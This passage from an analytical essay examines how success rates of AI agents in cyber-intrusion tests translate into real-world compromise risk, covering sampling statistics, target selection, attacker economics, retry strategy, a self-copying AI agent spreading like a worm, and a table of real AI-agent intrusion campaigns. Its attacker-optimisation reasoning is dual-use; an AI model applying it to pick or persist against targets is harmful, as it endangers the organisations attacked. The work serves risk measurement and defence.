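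AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about what the models can do, because they have succeeded in one setting and might manage more. But neither 12 of 12 nor the lower end of its interval can be treated as a floor on the chance that a real company is compromised, because a company with an alert security team and no intruder already inside could well be harder to compromise than Zero Energy. Several conditions push the measured rate up and several push it down, but nobody has measured how large most of these effects are, so assuming that they cancel out would be a guess.

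### Twelve runs on one network

The 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts runs from about 74% to 100%. It applies only to further runs by the same model on Zero Energy under the same conditions. The data give no support for extending it to other networks of that kind.

Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra either has a 95% chance of success on each attempt against any network of this type, or always gets through half of these networks and never gets through the rest. The chance of seeing 12 out of 12 on a randomly chosen network is $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, in the first case and 50% in the second. The result barely helps tell the two cases apart, yet the chance of success on the next network is 95% in the first and 50% in the second. Running the model on Zero Energy another twelve times wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty is about other networks.

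There is a general formula for this. Let $\mu$ be the average of $p_i$ over a population of targets and $\tau^2$ its variance, which measures between-target variation. If testers draw $m$ targets at random and make $n$ independent attempts on each, the variance of the overall success rate they observe is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - \tau^2}{mn}$$

The first term is the error from sampling only some of the targets. The second is the error from chance in individual attempts. Increasing $n$, the number of attempts per target, shrinks only the second term.

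For example, the population of hosts described earlier by a beta distribution with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$ has an average success rate of 20% and a $\tau^2$ of about 0.046. The table shows the standard error, which is the typical distance between the rate that testers observe and the true average.

| Targets | Attempts on each | Total attempts | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
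| 1 | 12 | 12 | 23.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.4 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.3 |

We learn less about the population from a thousand attempts on one host than from twelve attempts on twelve hosts. The fourth row is structured like the benchmark of 20 vulnerable servers. That benchmark's plan calls for 600 runs, but its sample size for drawing conclusions about other servers is 20.

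Testers understandably prefer many runs on few targets. Another GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs about $168, while another network of the same quality would take about five months to build. At that pace, one team would need five years to build twelve.

Testing a single network also isn't enough to estimate $\tau^2$. The calculation above works only because I assumed a distribution, and one network isn't enough to check that assumption.

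### Three hundred servers

A test published in June 2026 set 19 models against 300 servers with a mix of secure and vulnerable services. The models' scores ranged from 10.7% (32 servers) to 69.3% (208 servers). If the servers are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 8% to 15% for the worst model and 64% to 74% for the best.

Unlike the Zero Energy interval, these intervals extend to new targets, but only to new servers of the kind the designers assembled. As with the decoys in AgentCyberRange, the designers chose the proportion of secure services, and a different proportion could have given the same model a different score.

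The two tests used different models, budgets and definitions of success, so they don't show that Zero Energy is the easier target, even though its lowest plausible rate is about the same as the top of the best model's interval here. The larger test covers more servers, so a model that happened to suit one unusual server would gain only a third of a percentage point from that server.

Breadth alone doesn't measure between-target variation either. The 1,435 attempts in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* amount to almost exactly one per model on each challenge. With one attempt each, a challenge that a model solves half the time looks the same as one that it always solves or never solves. Two attempts per target are enough to fix this. If the attempts are independent, the share of targets on which both succeed estimates the average of $p_i^2$, and

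$$\tau^2 = \mathbb{E}[p_i^2] - \mu^2$$

In the beta population, both attempts would succeed on 8.6% of hosts, compared with 4% if every host had the same 20% rate. With a fixed number of attempts, a tester forecasting campaigns against real hosts should therefore usually make a few attempts on each of many targets.

### Reweighting by type of host

If a test covers several types of host, an analyst can correct for a mix that differs from the real one. Survey statisticians do the same when a poll has reached too many pensioners, and they call it poststratification. The inputs are a success rate $\hat{p}_h$ for each type $h$ and the share $w_h$ of real hosts that belong to that type. The estimate is

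$$\hat{p} = \sum_h w_h \, \hat{p}_h$$

The shares should be calculated only among hosts with a usable weakness, because the conversion accounts for the exploitable share $v$ separately. Shares calculated among all hosts would give too much weight to well-maintained host types.

On the Fudan group's web tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 35% of vulnerabilities two interactions away from an application's starting page and on 11% of those six away. A test with equal numbers of each would give an overall success rate of 23%. If nine in ten real weaknesses were six interactions away and the rest were two away, the reweighted rate would be $0.1 \times 35\% + 0.9 \times 11\%$, or about 13%. The same agent would score higher on the test only because the test has a larger share of easy targets.

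Estimating the probability of compromise over several attempts requires applying the retry formula to each type before averaging, as explained earlier. The result will usually still be too high, because hosts of the same type also differ. In this example, applying the formula to each type gives 34% for three attempts and applying it to the overall average gives 35%, so sorting by depth removes hardly any of the error.

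Host types missing from the test are a more serious problem. Zero Energy had no cloud systems, so no weighting of its results can produce a rate for them. If 40% of real hosts belong to untested types and the rate on the rest is 13%, the overall rate could be anything from 8% to 48%. An analyst who assumes that the untested types resemble the tested ones will report 13% and hide that range. Irregular reports no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but that does not justify entering a rate of zero for such hosts.

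Reweighting can also make an estimate depend on very little data. If a test has 95 easy targets and 5 hard ones, and the real proportions are the reverse, the corrected figure depends almost entirely on five machines. The benchmark of 20 vulnerable servers is an extreme case, because each server has a different main type of weakness. That gives good coverage, but when an agent does badly on a server, nobody can tell whether it struggles with that type of weakness or just with that server.

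### Asking experts

When a test lacks the right types of host, somebody has to judge how its results apply to real networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who knows such networks well, did so informally after the Zero Energy results. 陈 reports that Haigh thought the latest models could, and probably would, breach the networks of some British organisations, given the level of security the NCSC usually sees. His judgement was about whether some organisations would be breached, so it doesn't give a probability for any particular one.

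Formal elicitation asks for the missing numbers. The analyst divides an attack scenario into steps, shows experts what a model can do on a benchmark, and asks how likely an attacker with that model's help is to get through each step. If $q_j$ is the chance of completing step $j$ given success at all the earlier steps, and there are $J$ steps, then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} q_j$$

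In March 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published a pilot in which experts used information from Cybench to estimate probabilities of this kind. In December 2025, its researchers published nine models of different cyberattack scenarios. The models used scores from Cybench and from BountyBench, a benchmark that attaches dollar values to vulnerabilities, to estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm results. Human experts supplied some of the estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. Language models simulating experts supplied others.

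The December models link the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which uncertain quantities depend on which others. A computer then repeatedly draws values for all of them, which gives a range of outcomes instead of the single figure that multiplication would give. The links can change the result substantially. If two steps each succeed half the time for unrelated reasons, both succeed 25% of the time. If both depend on whether the same administrator has been careless, the figure could be as high as 50%.

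Small errors in the estimate for each step also compound. Four steps judged to succeed 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time give an overall chance of 16.8%. If every judgement is ten percentage points too high, the true figure is half that, 8.4%. Experts who share a bias will make the same error at each step, and averaging their answers won't remove it. Agreement between human experts and simulated ones is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, since language models have learned from much the same reports the experts read.

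My larger doubt about this approach concerns the benchmark score that the experts start from.

In the trial by Lin and colleagues, CyAgent scored 19.4 points on the live network with GPT-5 and 23.6 with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 had done better on Cybench, by 45.9% to 35%. One run of each could easily mislead, but scores on Irregular's short challenges were also a poor guide to success on Zero Energy. When a model's score on the challenges rose from 94% to 100%, its success rate on Zero Energy went roughly from near zero to near certainty, and the scores alone would have given an expert little reason to predict that change.

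Elicitation is still the only one of these methods that can produce a number for a situation nobody has tested, such as a long attack on a monitored company. Its estimates are most useful when the experts state them precisely enough to test against recorded attacks.

### Trials on live networks

The most direct way to avoid the differences between test machines and real ones is to test agents on real ones, with the owner's permission. Lin and colleagues did this on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities. The better of two configurations of the ARTEMIS agent, which combined several models from 2025, submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

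These were working machines that the university actively maintained. It scanned for vulnerabilities every month, set deadlines for repairs and required firewalls on individual hosts, with stricter controls for higher-risk systems. No one had planted vulnerabilities for the agents to find. The trial is therefore strong evidence that agents could already find genuine weaknesses in a maintained network in 2025.

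Dividing the 9 vulnerabilities by 8,000 hosts gives about 0.1%, which is not a per-host compromise rate. One vulnerability may affect many machines, several may affect the same machine, and some findings in the trial were less serious than a takeover. Participants could also earn a reduced score for vulnerabilities they had confirmed but not exploited.

The 8,000 figure is an equally unsuitable denominator, because it counts the hosts the agent was allowed to attack, not those it tried to attack. Ten hours spread evenly over 8,000 hosts is 4.5 seconds each. ARTEMIS ran an average of nearly three sub-agents at once, which raises that to about 13 seconds, still far too short for a full attempt. The agent presumably scanned most hosts only briefly or not at all.

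Other features of the trial would distort even a properly counted rate. Every participant received an account with a student's permissions, so the results don't describe an attacker who starts with nothing. The scoring rewarded technically complex findings over the easy ones that a criminal would look for first. An IT staff member watched the network for problems during the agents' runs, but the trial was authorised and wasn't designed to test whether defenders would throw an intruder out. The researchers worked with IT staff to repair what participants found, so later participants may have faced a slightly different network.

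The human results suggest that any single run misses many vulnerabilities. The ten professionals made 69 valid findings, which covered 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Most of the testers found the same two, but most of the others were found by only one or two people, so an eleventh tester would probably have found something new. The number of findings in one run therefore depends more on where that tester looked than on how many weak hosts there were. Each of the ten found at least one critical vulnerability that gave system or administrator access, which is alarming for the university as a whole but doesn't show the risk to any one of its computers.

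A live trial could measure a per-host rate by listing the hosts, drawing a random sample, giving the agent a full attempt on each, and counting the hosts on which it gained control. Repairs would have to wait until the trial ended, or the analysis would have to allow for them. The result would combine $v$ and $p_i$, since many of the sampled hosts would have no usable weakness. This is an advantage for an owner who wants to know the overall risk from one attempt.

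Measuring a low success rate requires attempts on many hosts. If the agent failed on all of 300 sampled hosts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a full attempt on all 8,000 of the university's hosts would produce about eight successes, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.2%. That interval assumes the hosts are independent, but machines managed by one department tend to share software, settings and mistakes. The 8,000 hosts may therefore be little more informative than a single target for predicting what would happen at another organisation.

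## Chosen hosts, searched-for hosts and random encounters

Researchers need a random sample of hosts, but few attackers choose their victims that way. Some want one particular host, some look for hosts that seem vulnerable, and some try whatever they come across. The same agent could compromise 2% of the hosts it attacks under one of these approaches and 33% under another, so anyone converting per-attempt success rates has to specify which approach they assume.

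### Random hosts

A random target is a host that the attacker meets without any selection. In a population with exploitable share $v$, its probability of compromise is

$$P(\text{random host falls}) = v \times \bar{W}$$

where $\bar{W}$ is the average chance that a campaign succeeds, taken over the exploitable hosts only. For a single attempt, $\bar{W}$ is the average of $p_i$ among those hosts. For a longer campaign, it is the average of $W_k$, the formula that combines $k$ attempts with the closing probability $d$. If 4% of hosts are exploitable and a campaign succeeds on half of those, a random host has a 2% chance of falling.

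If a test includes secure machines, the agent's success rate already reflects failures on them, so multiplying that rate by $v$ counts secure hosts twice. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of attempts on a test in which only half of the machines are exploitable. Its success rate on exploitable machines is 40%, so if $v$ = 4%, a single attempt on a random host succeeds 1.6% of the time. Multiplying the published 20% by 4% gives 0.8%, which is too low.

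The two factors also have to describe the same flaws. If testers measured $\bar{W}$ on servers with an easy, well-known flaw, an analyst shouldn't multiply it by the share of hosts with any flaw, since many of those flaws would be much harder to exploit.

### Searched-for hosts

A searched-for target is a host that the attacker picks because it looks vulnerable. Let $s$ be the share of exploitable hosts that the search flags, and $f$ the share of other hosts that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' theorem, the share of flagged hosts that are truly exploitable is

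$$P(\text{exploitable} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{sv}{sv + f(1-v)}$$

and this replaces $v$ in the calculation. Take 10,000 hosts with $v$ = 4%, $s$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.02. The search flags 360 of the 400 exploitable hosts and 192 of the 9,600 others. So 360 of the 552 flagged hosts, or 65%, are exploitable, and a campaign that succeeds on half of exploitable hosts will succeed on 33% of flagged ones.

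That last step assumes that the exploitable hosts the search finds are as easy to compromise as those it misses. The hosts it finds may well be easier, because attackers often already know how to exploit weaknesses that are visible from outside.

Reducing false flags usually helps an attacker more than finding extra hosts. In the example, a search that missed nothing ($s$ = 1) would raise the exploitable share of flagged hosts only from 65% to 68%. Halving $f$ would raise it to 79%. The rarer exploitable hosts are, the lower $f$ has to be:

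| Exploitable share $v$ | $f$ = 20% | $f$ = 2% | $f$ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 4% | 16% | 65% | 95% |
| 0.4% | 1.8% | 15% | 64% |
| 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 15% |

Each entry is the exploitable share of flagged hosts when $s$ = 0.9. A search method that works well for a common weakness can therefore be nearly useless for a rare one. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Cormac Herley describes signs that give a 90% chance of a good target when one target in 100 is good, but only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is. The article uses an approximation that is accurate only when the resulting chance is small, and Bayes' theorem in full puts the second chance at about 0.9%.

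The article also shows how hard it is to build a good classifier. After decades of work and millions of examples, mammograms are about 14.5 times as likely to flag a patient with cancer as a healthy one. The same ratio, $s/f$, is 45 in the 10,000-host example. At 14.5, only 38% of the flagged hosts would be exploitable. Computers may be easier to classify than patients, since many announce which software they run, but those announcements are poor evidence of weakness.

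*Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) checked how often commercial scanning services are right when they list a host as vulnerable. The services find weaknesses by inferring them from a server's banner, the text that gives its software and version, or by sending a harmless test request and examining the response. Huang and colleagues ran their own test requests against 104,930 internet services, looking for 37 known flaws. They confirmed most of the flags that Shodan, the market leader, had based on test requests, but found that over 95% of its banner-based flags were false. One reason is that software makers often repair an old version without changing its version number.

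A figure like this is more useful for a conversion than separate estimates of $s$ and $f$, because it directly measures the exploitable share of flagged hosts in a real population. If 5% of banner-based flags are right and $\bar{W}$ is 50%, a campaign against a flagged host succeeds 2.5% of the time. The flag could still be valuable to an attacker. If only one host in a thousand had the flaw, a flagged host would be fifty times as likely to have it as a host picked at random. The true share of wrong flags may be slightly below 95%, because the researchers' tool missed four vulnerable servers in a separate trial on machines whose condition they knew.

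In that trial, 86% of Shodan's flags were correct. This figure doesn't apply to the internet, because the researchers chose how many of the servers would be vulnerable. With the same $s$ and $f$, the percentage would be lower wherever vulnerable servers are rarer.

Agents also have to decide where to spend their effort. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten websites they had built, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident. Given one site at a time, the models solved nine of the ten challenges, most for under $1 per success. When the testers gave an agent the whole domain that hosted the challenges, it solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents moved from site to site and tested each one superficially instead of following up the most promising leads.

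The factor of 2 to 2.5 is probably too low for real searches. Every site in the test had been built with a weakness, so $v$ was effectively 1 and the extra cost came only from poor choices about where to look. If 4% of hosts were exploitable and an agent put the same effort into each, that alone would make each success 25 times as expensive. The challenges solved in the wide test may also have been the easier ones, in which case a comparison on identical challenges would show a larger increase. However, the test used models from 2025, and Wiz Research and Irregular expect better agents to narrow the gap.

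### Named hosts

A named target is a host that the attacker chose in advance. If host $i$ has a weakness that the agent could find and use, its probability of compromise is $W_i$, the chance that a campaign against it succeeds. If it has none, the probability is zero. Neither value depends on how many other hosts are exploitable. An owner who uses $v$ here is substituting the average for the host's unknown condition.

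That is reasonable as a starting point, provided the owner updates it. In the earlier example, a host that the search did not flag has a chance of being exploitable of

$$\frac{(1-s)v}{(1-s)v + (1-f)(1-v)} = 0.4\%$$

so a clean result cuts the chance by a factor of about ten. A flag raises it from 4% to 65%. Both figures cover only the weaknesses that the search looks for.

Choosing a narrower population can matter just as much. *Expanding Access, Exposing Risk* (Elamri, Zanoria and colleagues, 2026) compared about 33,000 internet-facing hosts connected through Starlink, the satellite internet service, with a sample of 1.78 million others. In Haiti, the Starlink hosts had nine times as many known operating-system flaws per host as the others, and in Colombia six times as many. Much of the difference comes from the kind of machine. In South America, 70% of the exposed Starlink hosts ran one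 network-equipment maker's operating system, compared with 16% of other hosts there. A worldwide $v$ could therefore be far off for a Starlink router in Haiti.

The nine-fold difference is between counts of flaws, not shares of exploitable hosts, so a host with nine flaws counts nine times. Elamri and colleagues also identified the flaws by matching software descriptions to a public database, and many of the matches could be wrong, given what Huang and colleagues found about inferring flaws from banners.

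An attacker who wants one particular host can wait for it to become exploitable, whereas random and searched-for attacks need hosts that are exploitable now, and there are always some. If the particular host had a 1% chance each month of acquiring a usable weakness, independently of other months, the chance of at least one in a year would be 11%. An estimate for a long campaign should therefore use the chance that the host is exploitable at some point during the campaign, which can be much higher than $v$ on a given day.

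### Figures for the exploitable share

To measure $v$ properly, researchers would draw internet-facing hosts at random, test each for every weakness a given agent could use, and publish the share that had at least one. Existing figures fall short of this, usually because they use the wrong denominator.

The nearest candidate comes from CyCognito, a security company that tested over two million internet-exposed assets with simulated attacks as well as scans. BetaNews' *Internet-exposed assets reveal industry vulnerability profiles* reports results of 13.6% for cloud assets and 20.8% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It is unclear whether these are the shares of each asset type that were exploitable or the shares of exploitable assets that belonged to each type. The figures give no information about $v$ under the second reading. Under the first, 13.6% could stand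 in for $v$ among cloud systems, although an asset need not be a host and an exploitable flaw need not give control of one.

Counts of vulnerable hosts are easier to find than shares. *How quickly do we patch?* (Kopriva, 2025) tracks 30 months of Shodan's daily counts of hosts with flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. Dividing the count for one flaw by the number of hosts on the internet gives the share of hosts with that flaw. Elamri and colleagues began with about 230 million hosts outside Starlink, so 100,000 hosts with a particular flaw would be about 0.04% of that total. Kopriva warns that Shodan can detect only 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws then in the catalogue, and that its passive detection can make counts too high or too low. Adding up the shares for separate flaws would also count a neglected host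 once for each of its flaws.

Other statistics describe flaws instead of hosts. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that time. It would be wrong to use 1.4% as $v$, because a flaw can expose a million hosts or almost none, depending on how widely the program is used. The report is more useful for choosing which hosts to count, since a third of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, which many websites use to publish their pages.

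Patching records show how $v$ changes after a flaw becomes public. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyses more than a billion such records from 10,000 organisations over four years. According to VPNCentral's summary, *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*, the share of critical vulnerabilities still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63%. If, for illustration, 10% of hosts ran an affected program and 63% of those copies were still unpatched after a week, about 6.3% of hosts would still have the flaw. The organisations in the data keep records of their patching, so less careful owners may well do worse. For the half of 52 prominent flaws that attackers were using before disclosure, $v$ starts as the share of hosts that run the program.

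All these figures concern known software flaws, which are only one way into a host. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* attributes 7% of initial access to the exploitation of vulnerabilities, 24.6% to exposed services and 43.9% to valid accounts without a second login check. A fully patched host can therefore still be exploitable by an agent with a stolen password. A host's settings or a firewall in front of it may also stop an agent from using a known flaw that the host has. The share of hosts with known exploited flaws can thus be higher or lower than $v$. It can reasonably stand in for $v$ only if the attack relies on those flaws and the test measured $\bar{W}$ on the same ones.

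### Whether anyone attacks the host

An attacker's success rate is still not an owner's risk, because most hosts may never face a serious attempt:

$$P(\text{host falls}) = P(\text{attacked}) \times P(\text{falls} \mid \text{attacked})$$

Suppose the attacker in the 10,000-host example can run 50 campaigns. The attacker would compromise one host on average by choosing at random, and about 16 by choosing from the flagged list. Campaigns against flagged hosts succeed 33% of the time, but the average host in the population has only a 0.16% chance of being compromised. An exploitable host on the list has a 4.5% chance, because the attacker reaches only 50 of the 552 hosts listed.

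Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that most internet users escape harm each year despite poor security partly because an attack that works in a particular case may lose money when repeated on a large scale. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* adds that two billion users would outnumber even two million attackers by a thousand to one, so it is impossible for every user to have a persistent personal attacker.

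Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out when an attack pays. Let $C$ be the cost of an unsuccessful attack, $G$ the net gain from a successful one, and $u$ the share of targets on which an attack would pay off. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

$$u > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

A run on the harder challenges cost about $2 in Irregular and Wiz Research's tests. If a $2 attempt succeeds on 20% of exploitable hosts and $v$ is 4%, then $u$ is 0.8%, and the attacker must make $248 from each success to break even. On the flagged hosts, $u$ is 13% and the attacker must make $13 from each success, not counting the cost of the search.

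Herley then lets the attacker rank targets by how promising they look and choose how far down the list to go. In his main example, a good target ranks above a bad one 90% of the time, and a success earns nine times what a failure costs. When 10% of targets are good, the attacker profits most by attacking the top quarter of the population, which includes 82% of the good targets. When only 1% are good, the most profitable attack reaches only about 34% of the good targets. The ten-fold drop in good targets therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold, and Herley finds that with other parameter values it can cut them a thousand-fold. When good targets are rare, attackers also struggle to improve their ranking, because they need many victims to learn what victims look like.

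For a profit-seeking attacker, then, reducing $v$ can protect a population more than proportionally. But in Herley's model the best cut-off depends on

$$\frac{1-u}{u} \times \frac{C}{G}$$

so a ten-fold fall in the cost of an attack almost exactly cancels a ten-fold fall in the share of good targets. Cheaper AI agents could therefore bring hosts within reach that have so far been safe because nobody could attack them profitably. They don't make attacks free. Herley distinguishes such attacks from scalable ones like spam, whose total cost barely grows with the number of targets. For those, as he put it in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, "you attack everyone as often as possible." An agent uses paid computing time on every host, so its costs still rise with each one.

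Herley's model defines a good target more narrowly than $v$ does. If the attacker breaks into an account but can't move money out of it, the model counts the attack as a failure, though the owner would still call it a compromise. The profit condition also doesn't apply to a state-backed group, or to an agent that spreads without regard to money.

Records of hacked websites show how strongly attackers' choices can affect who gets compromised. In *Hacking is not random*, Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore used the case-control method from medicine to compare .com websites that criminals had taken over in 2011–2013 with 210,496 .com domains chosen at random. Compared with sites running no content management system, sites running WordPress, a popular one, had 4.4 times the odds of hosting a fake login page, and sites running Joomla, another popular one, had 7.1 times the odds. The odds of being hacked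 to redirect visitors to unlicensed pharmacies were 17 times as high for WordPress sites and 24 times as high for Joomla sites.

Sites running outdated software were hacked less often than up-to-date ones. Each doubling in the number of servers running the same version of WordPress raised the odds of compromise by 20%. Vasek and colleagues suggest that criminals concentrate on popular versions because one method then works on many sites. If so, an old version can be easier to break into but hacked less often, because fewer people try. Sites that owners keep up to date may also be busier and more valuable to criminals, which this kind of study can't easily rule out. Either way, these odds ratios can't be read as ratios of $p_i$.

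The study's raw proportions also don't give the rate of compromise, because its hacked sites came from lists covering all of .com, while its comparison sample contains only about one in 430 of .com's roughly 90 million active domains. Hacked sites therefore make up 17% of the WordPress sites in its data on fake login pages (2,673 hacked sites and 13,101 from the comparison sample). Scaling the sample up to all of .com gives about 5.6 million WordPress sites, of which 0.05% appeared on the lists during the seven weeks of reports. This is a rough minimum because the lists would have missed some hacked sites, and Vasek and colleagues make no claim about the overall rate.

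### Leaving after each failure

After a failed attempt, an attacker can retry the same host or move to another. In the three invented populations used earlier to compare costs, moving on after one failure never cost more than retrying. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Bang for the Buck* that this holds for any distribution of difficulty.

Their paper is about getting a language model to solve as many problems as possible within a fixed number of attempts. The method they propose, Reset-and-Discard, gives each problem one attempt in turn, drops the problems that the model solves, and returns to the others only after every problem has had its turn. It assumes that the problems are interchangeable and that attempts on each are independent. The average number of attempts per solved problem, if the model makes up to $k$ attempts before leaving, is

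$$\frac{\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (1 - \text{pass@}j)}{\text{pass@}k}$$

where pass@0 is zero. This is never lower for a larger $k$, so $k = 1$ is the best choice.

Each failure is evidence that a host's $p_i$ is low, so an untried host offers a better chance. Staying would be as good as leaving only if every host had the same $p_i$.

Meir and colleagues replayed recorded attempts in random order to compare Reset-and-Discard with a policy of working on each problem until the model solves it. A small Llama model solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems with one attempt at each, but only 34% with the same total number of attempts under the persistent policy. On a set of real software faults, where each attempt was a full run by a coding agent, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same number of problems.

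Those figures overstate what most attackers would save, because they use an attacker who never gives up as the baseline. In the beta population with an average success rate of 20%, leaving a host after three failures instead of one raises the number of attempts per compromised host by only 27%.

### When staying is better

The proof fails if attempts on the same host build on each other. In the beta population, the chance of success falls from 20% to 14% after one failure, so an attacker should stay on the same host only if what the agent learned multiplies its chance on the next attempt by at least 1.4. In preliminary experiments, Meir and colleagues found that Reset-and-Discard also beat a method that showed the model its previous wrong answer. That result may not carry over to intrusions, because a model probably learns much less from a wrong answer to a short problem than from several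 hours inside a network.

Reaching a new host can also be expensive. An attacker may have to find it, study it and obtain some initial access before the first attempt. If this costs $A$ per host and each attempt costs $C$, the expected cost per success is

$$\frac{A + C\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (1 - \text{pass@}j)}{\text{pass@}k}$$

In the beta population, leaving after one attempt is best when $A$ is zero. If $A$ equals the cost of one attempt, two attempts per host are best. If $A$ equals the cost of five attempts, seven are best, and each success costs $17.5C$, compared with $30C$ for leaving after one. The more an attacker spends on finding a promising host, the more attempts it is worth making there, as with any other set-up cost.

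Moving on to another host may not help if the hosts are too similar. Meir and colleagues treat each problem as a fresh draw from the population. But if a hundred hosts run the same software with the same settings, an agent that fails on one because it can't exploit the software's flaw will probably fail on the other ninety-nine.

Some attackers can't accept a substitute. A group that wants a particular ministry's files gets no benefit from compromising a school, so the number of successes per attempt is the wrong measure of its prospects. Other attackers prefer one host but would settle for another, as some real campaigns that moved to softer targets suggest. Such an attacker should compare hosts by multiplying each one's chance of success by its value. After ten failures in the beta population, the next attempt on the same host has a 4% chance of success, so staying makes sense only if that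 host is worth at least five times as much as a fresh one with a 20% chance.

### Depletion

Leaving a host after every failed attempt works best when there are always new hosts to try. In a limited pool, the attacker compromises the easy hosts first and then has to return to those that have already withstood an attempt. The table applies Reset-and-Discard to 100 hosts from the beta population.

| Round | Attempts in the round | Hosts compromised in the round | Success rate |
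|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 11 | 14% |
| 3 | 69 | 8 | 11% |
| 10 | 41 | 2 | 4% |

The agent is equally skilled in every round. After ten rounds, it has made about 590 attempts and compromised 61 hosts. An attacker who made up to ten attempts on each host before moving to the next would end with the same totals, but would have compromised only about 10 hosts after the first 100 attempts, instead of 20. In a limited pool, switching hosts after each attempt produces successes earlier but doesn't increase the total, unless the attacker runs out of money or the defenders respond before the end.

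Because of depletion, a success rate observed in the first days after a flaw becomes known will be too high for a forecast of the following months. A rate observed late in a campaign comes from hosts that have already survived earlier attacks, so it is too low for hosts that have not yet been attacked.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from host to host, provided an early example. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled Code Red, which spread in July 2001 by trying internet addresses at random. The standard model for this kind of spread is

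$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1 - a)$$

where $a$ is the share of vulnerable hosts already infected and $K$ is the rate at which each infected host causes new infections at the start. Because the addresses are random, $K$ is proportional to $v$. The factor $1 - a$ represents depletion: once 90% of the vulnerable hosts have the worm, nine in ten of the vulnerable hosts that it finds are already infected.

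Staniford and colleagues compared worms that scan at random with worms that start from a hit list of addresses collected in advance. The first kind finds random targets and the second uses searched-for ones. Suskin notes in lecture slides titled *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* that random scanning starts slowly and often repeats itself, whereas simulated worms with a complete hit list infected nearly all their targets in under thirty seconds.

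An AI agent that copies itself would depend even more than a worm on its choice of targets, because a full attempt takes minutes or hours instead of a fraction of a second. In the earlier illustration with one suitable host in a thousand, a search with $s$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.02 would reduce the number of hosts tried for each new copy from about 3,000 to about 70. Defenders can raise $f$, and so the number of hosts tried, by setting out decoys that look vulnerable, like those in AgentCyberRange.

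Owners also deplete the pool by repairing their hosts. In Kopriva's charts, the number of hosts with a given exploited flaw mostly declined in a roughly straight line and then levelled off. The sharper drops came from owners retiring old products, not from faster patching. Repairs reduce $v$, but they probably also change which hosts are left. Owners who patch promptly are also likely to notice an attack, so the remaining exploitable hosts may have a lower closing probability $d$ than the original ones. Each would then be more likely to be compromised if attacked.

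New flaws also keep adding vulnerable hosts to the pool. VulnCheck found that attackers began using about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in the same period of the two previous years. Compromised hosts often remain available to other attackers. Vasek and colleagues found that owners later updated fewer than 5% of hacked WordPress sites, and that the updated sites were compromised again about half as often as the rest.

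## What recorded intrusions show

Attackers have been using AI agents against real organisations since at least September 2025. The share of attempted targets that they compromised would be a check on any rate converted from tests, but most published accounts count only the compromised targets.

Four cases come closest to giving both counts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against companies and government agencies. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers attackers who used Cairn, an open-source framework that lets a model run an intrusion in a loop. Unit 42 is the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor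 accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal, or small group, got into hundreds of firewall devices. McCarthy and Ramati's *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026) describes a campaign they named ARTEX-Harvester, one of a dozen that the security company Wiz is tracking. ARTEX is another open-source attack framework.

| Campaign | Tried | Compromised | How the attackers picked targets | What people did |
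|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage, detected September 2025 | about 30 organisations | "a handful" | by name | 10–20% of the effort, including key approvals |
| Cairn, August–September 2026 | at least 19 organisations | 10 organisations | by name | set goals, did some research, could step in |
| FortiGate, January–February 2026 | unknown | over 600 devices | mass scanning | ran the campaign with AI-written tools and plans |
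| ARTEX-Harvester, October–November 2026 | more than a dozen organisations | at least 1 organisation | apparently by opportunity | unclear |

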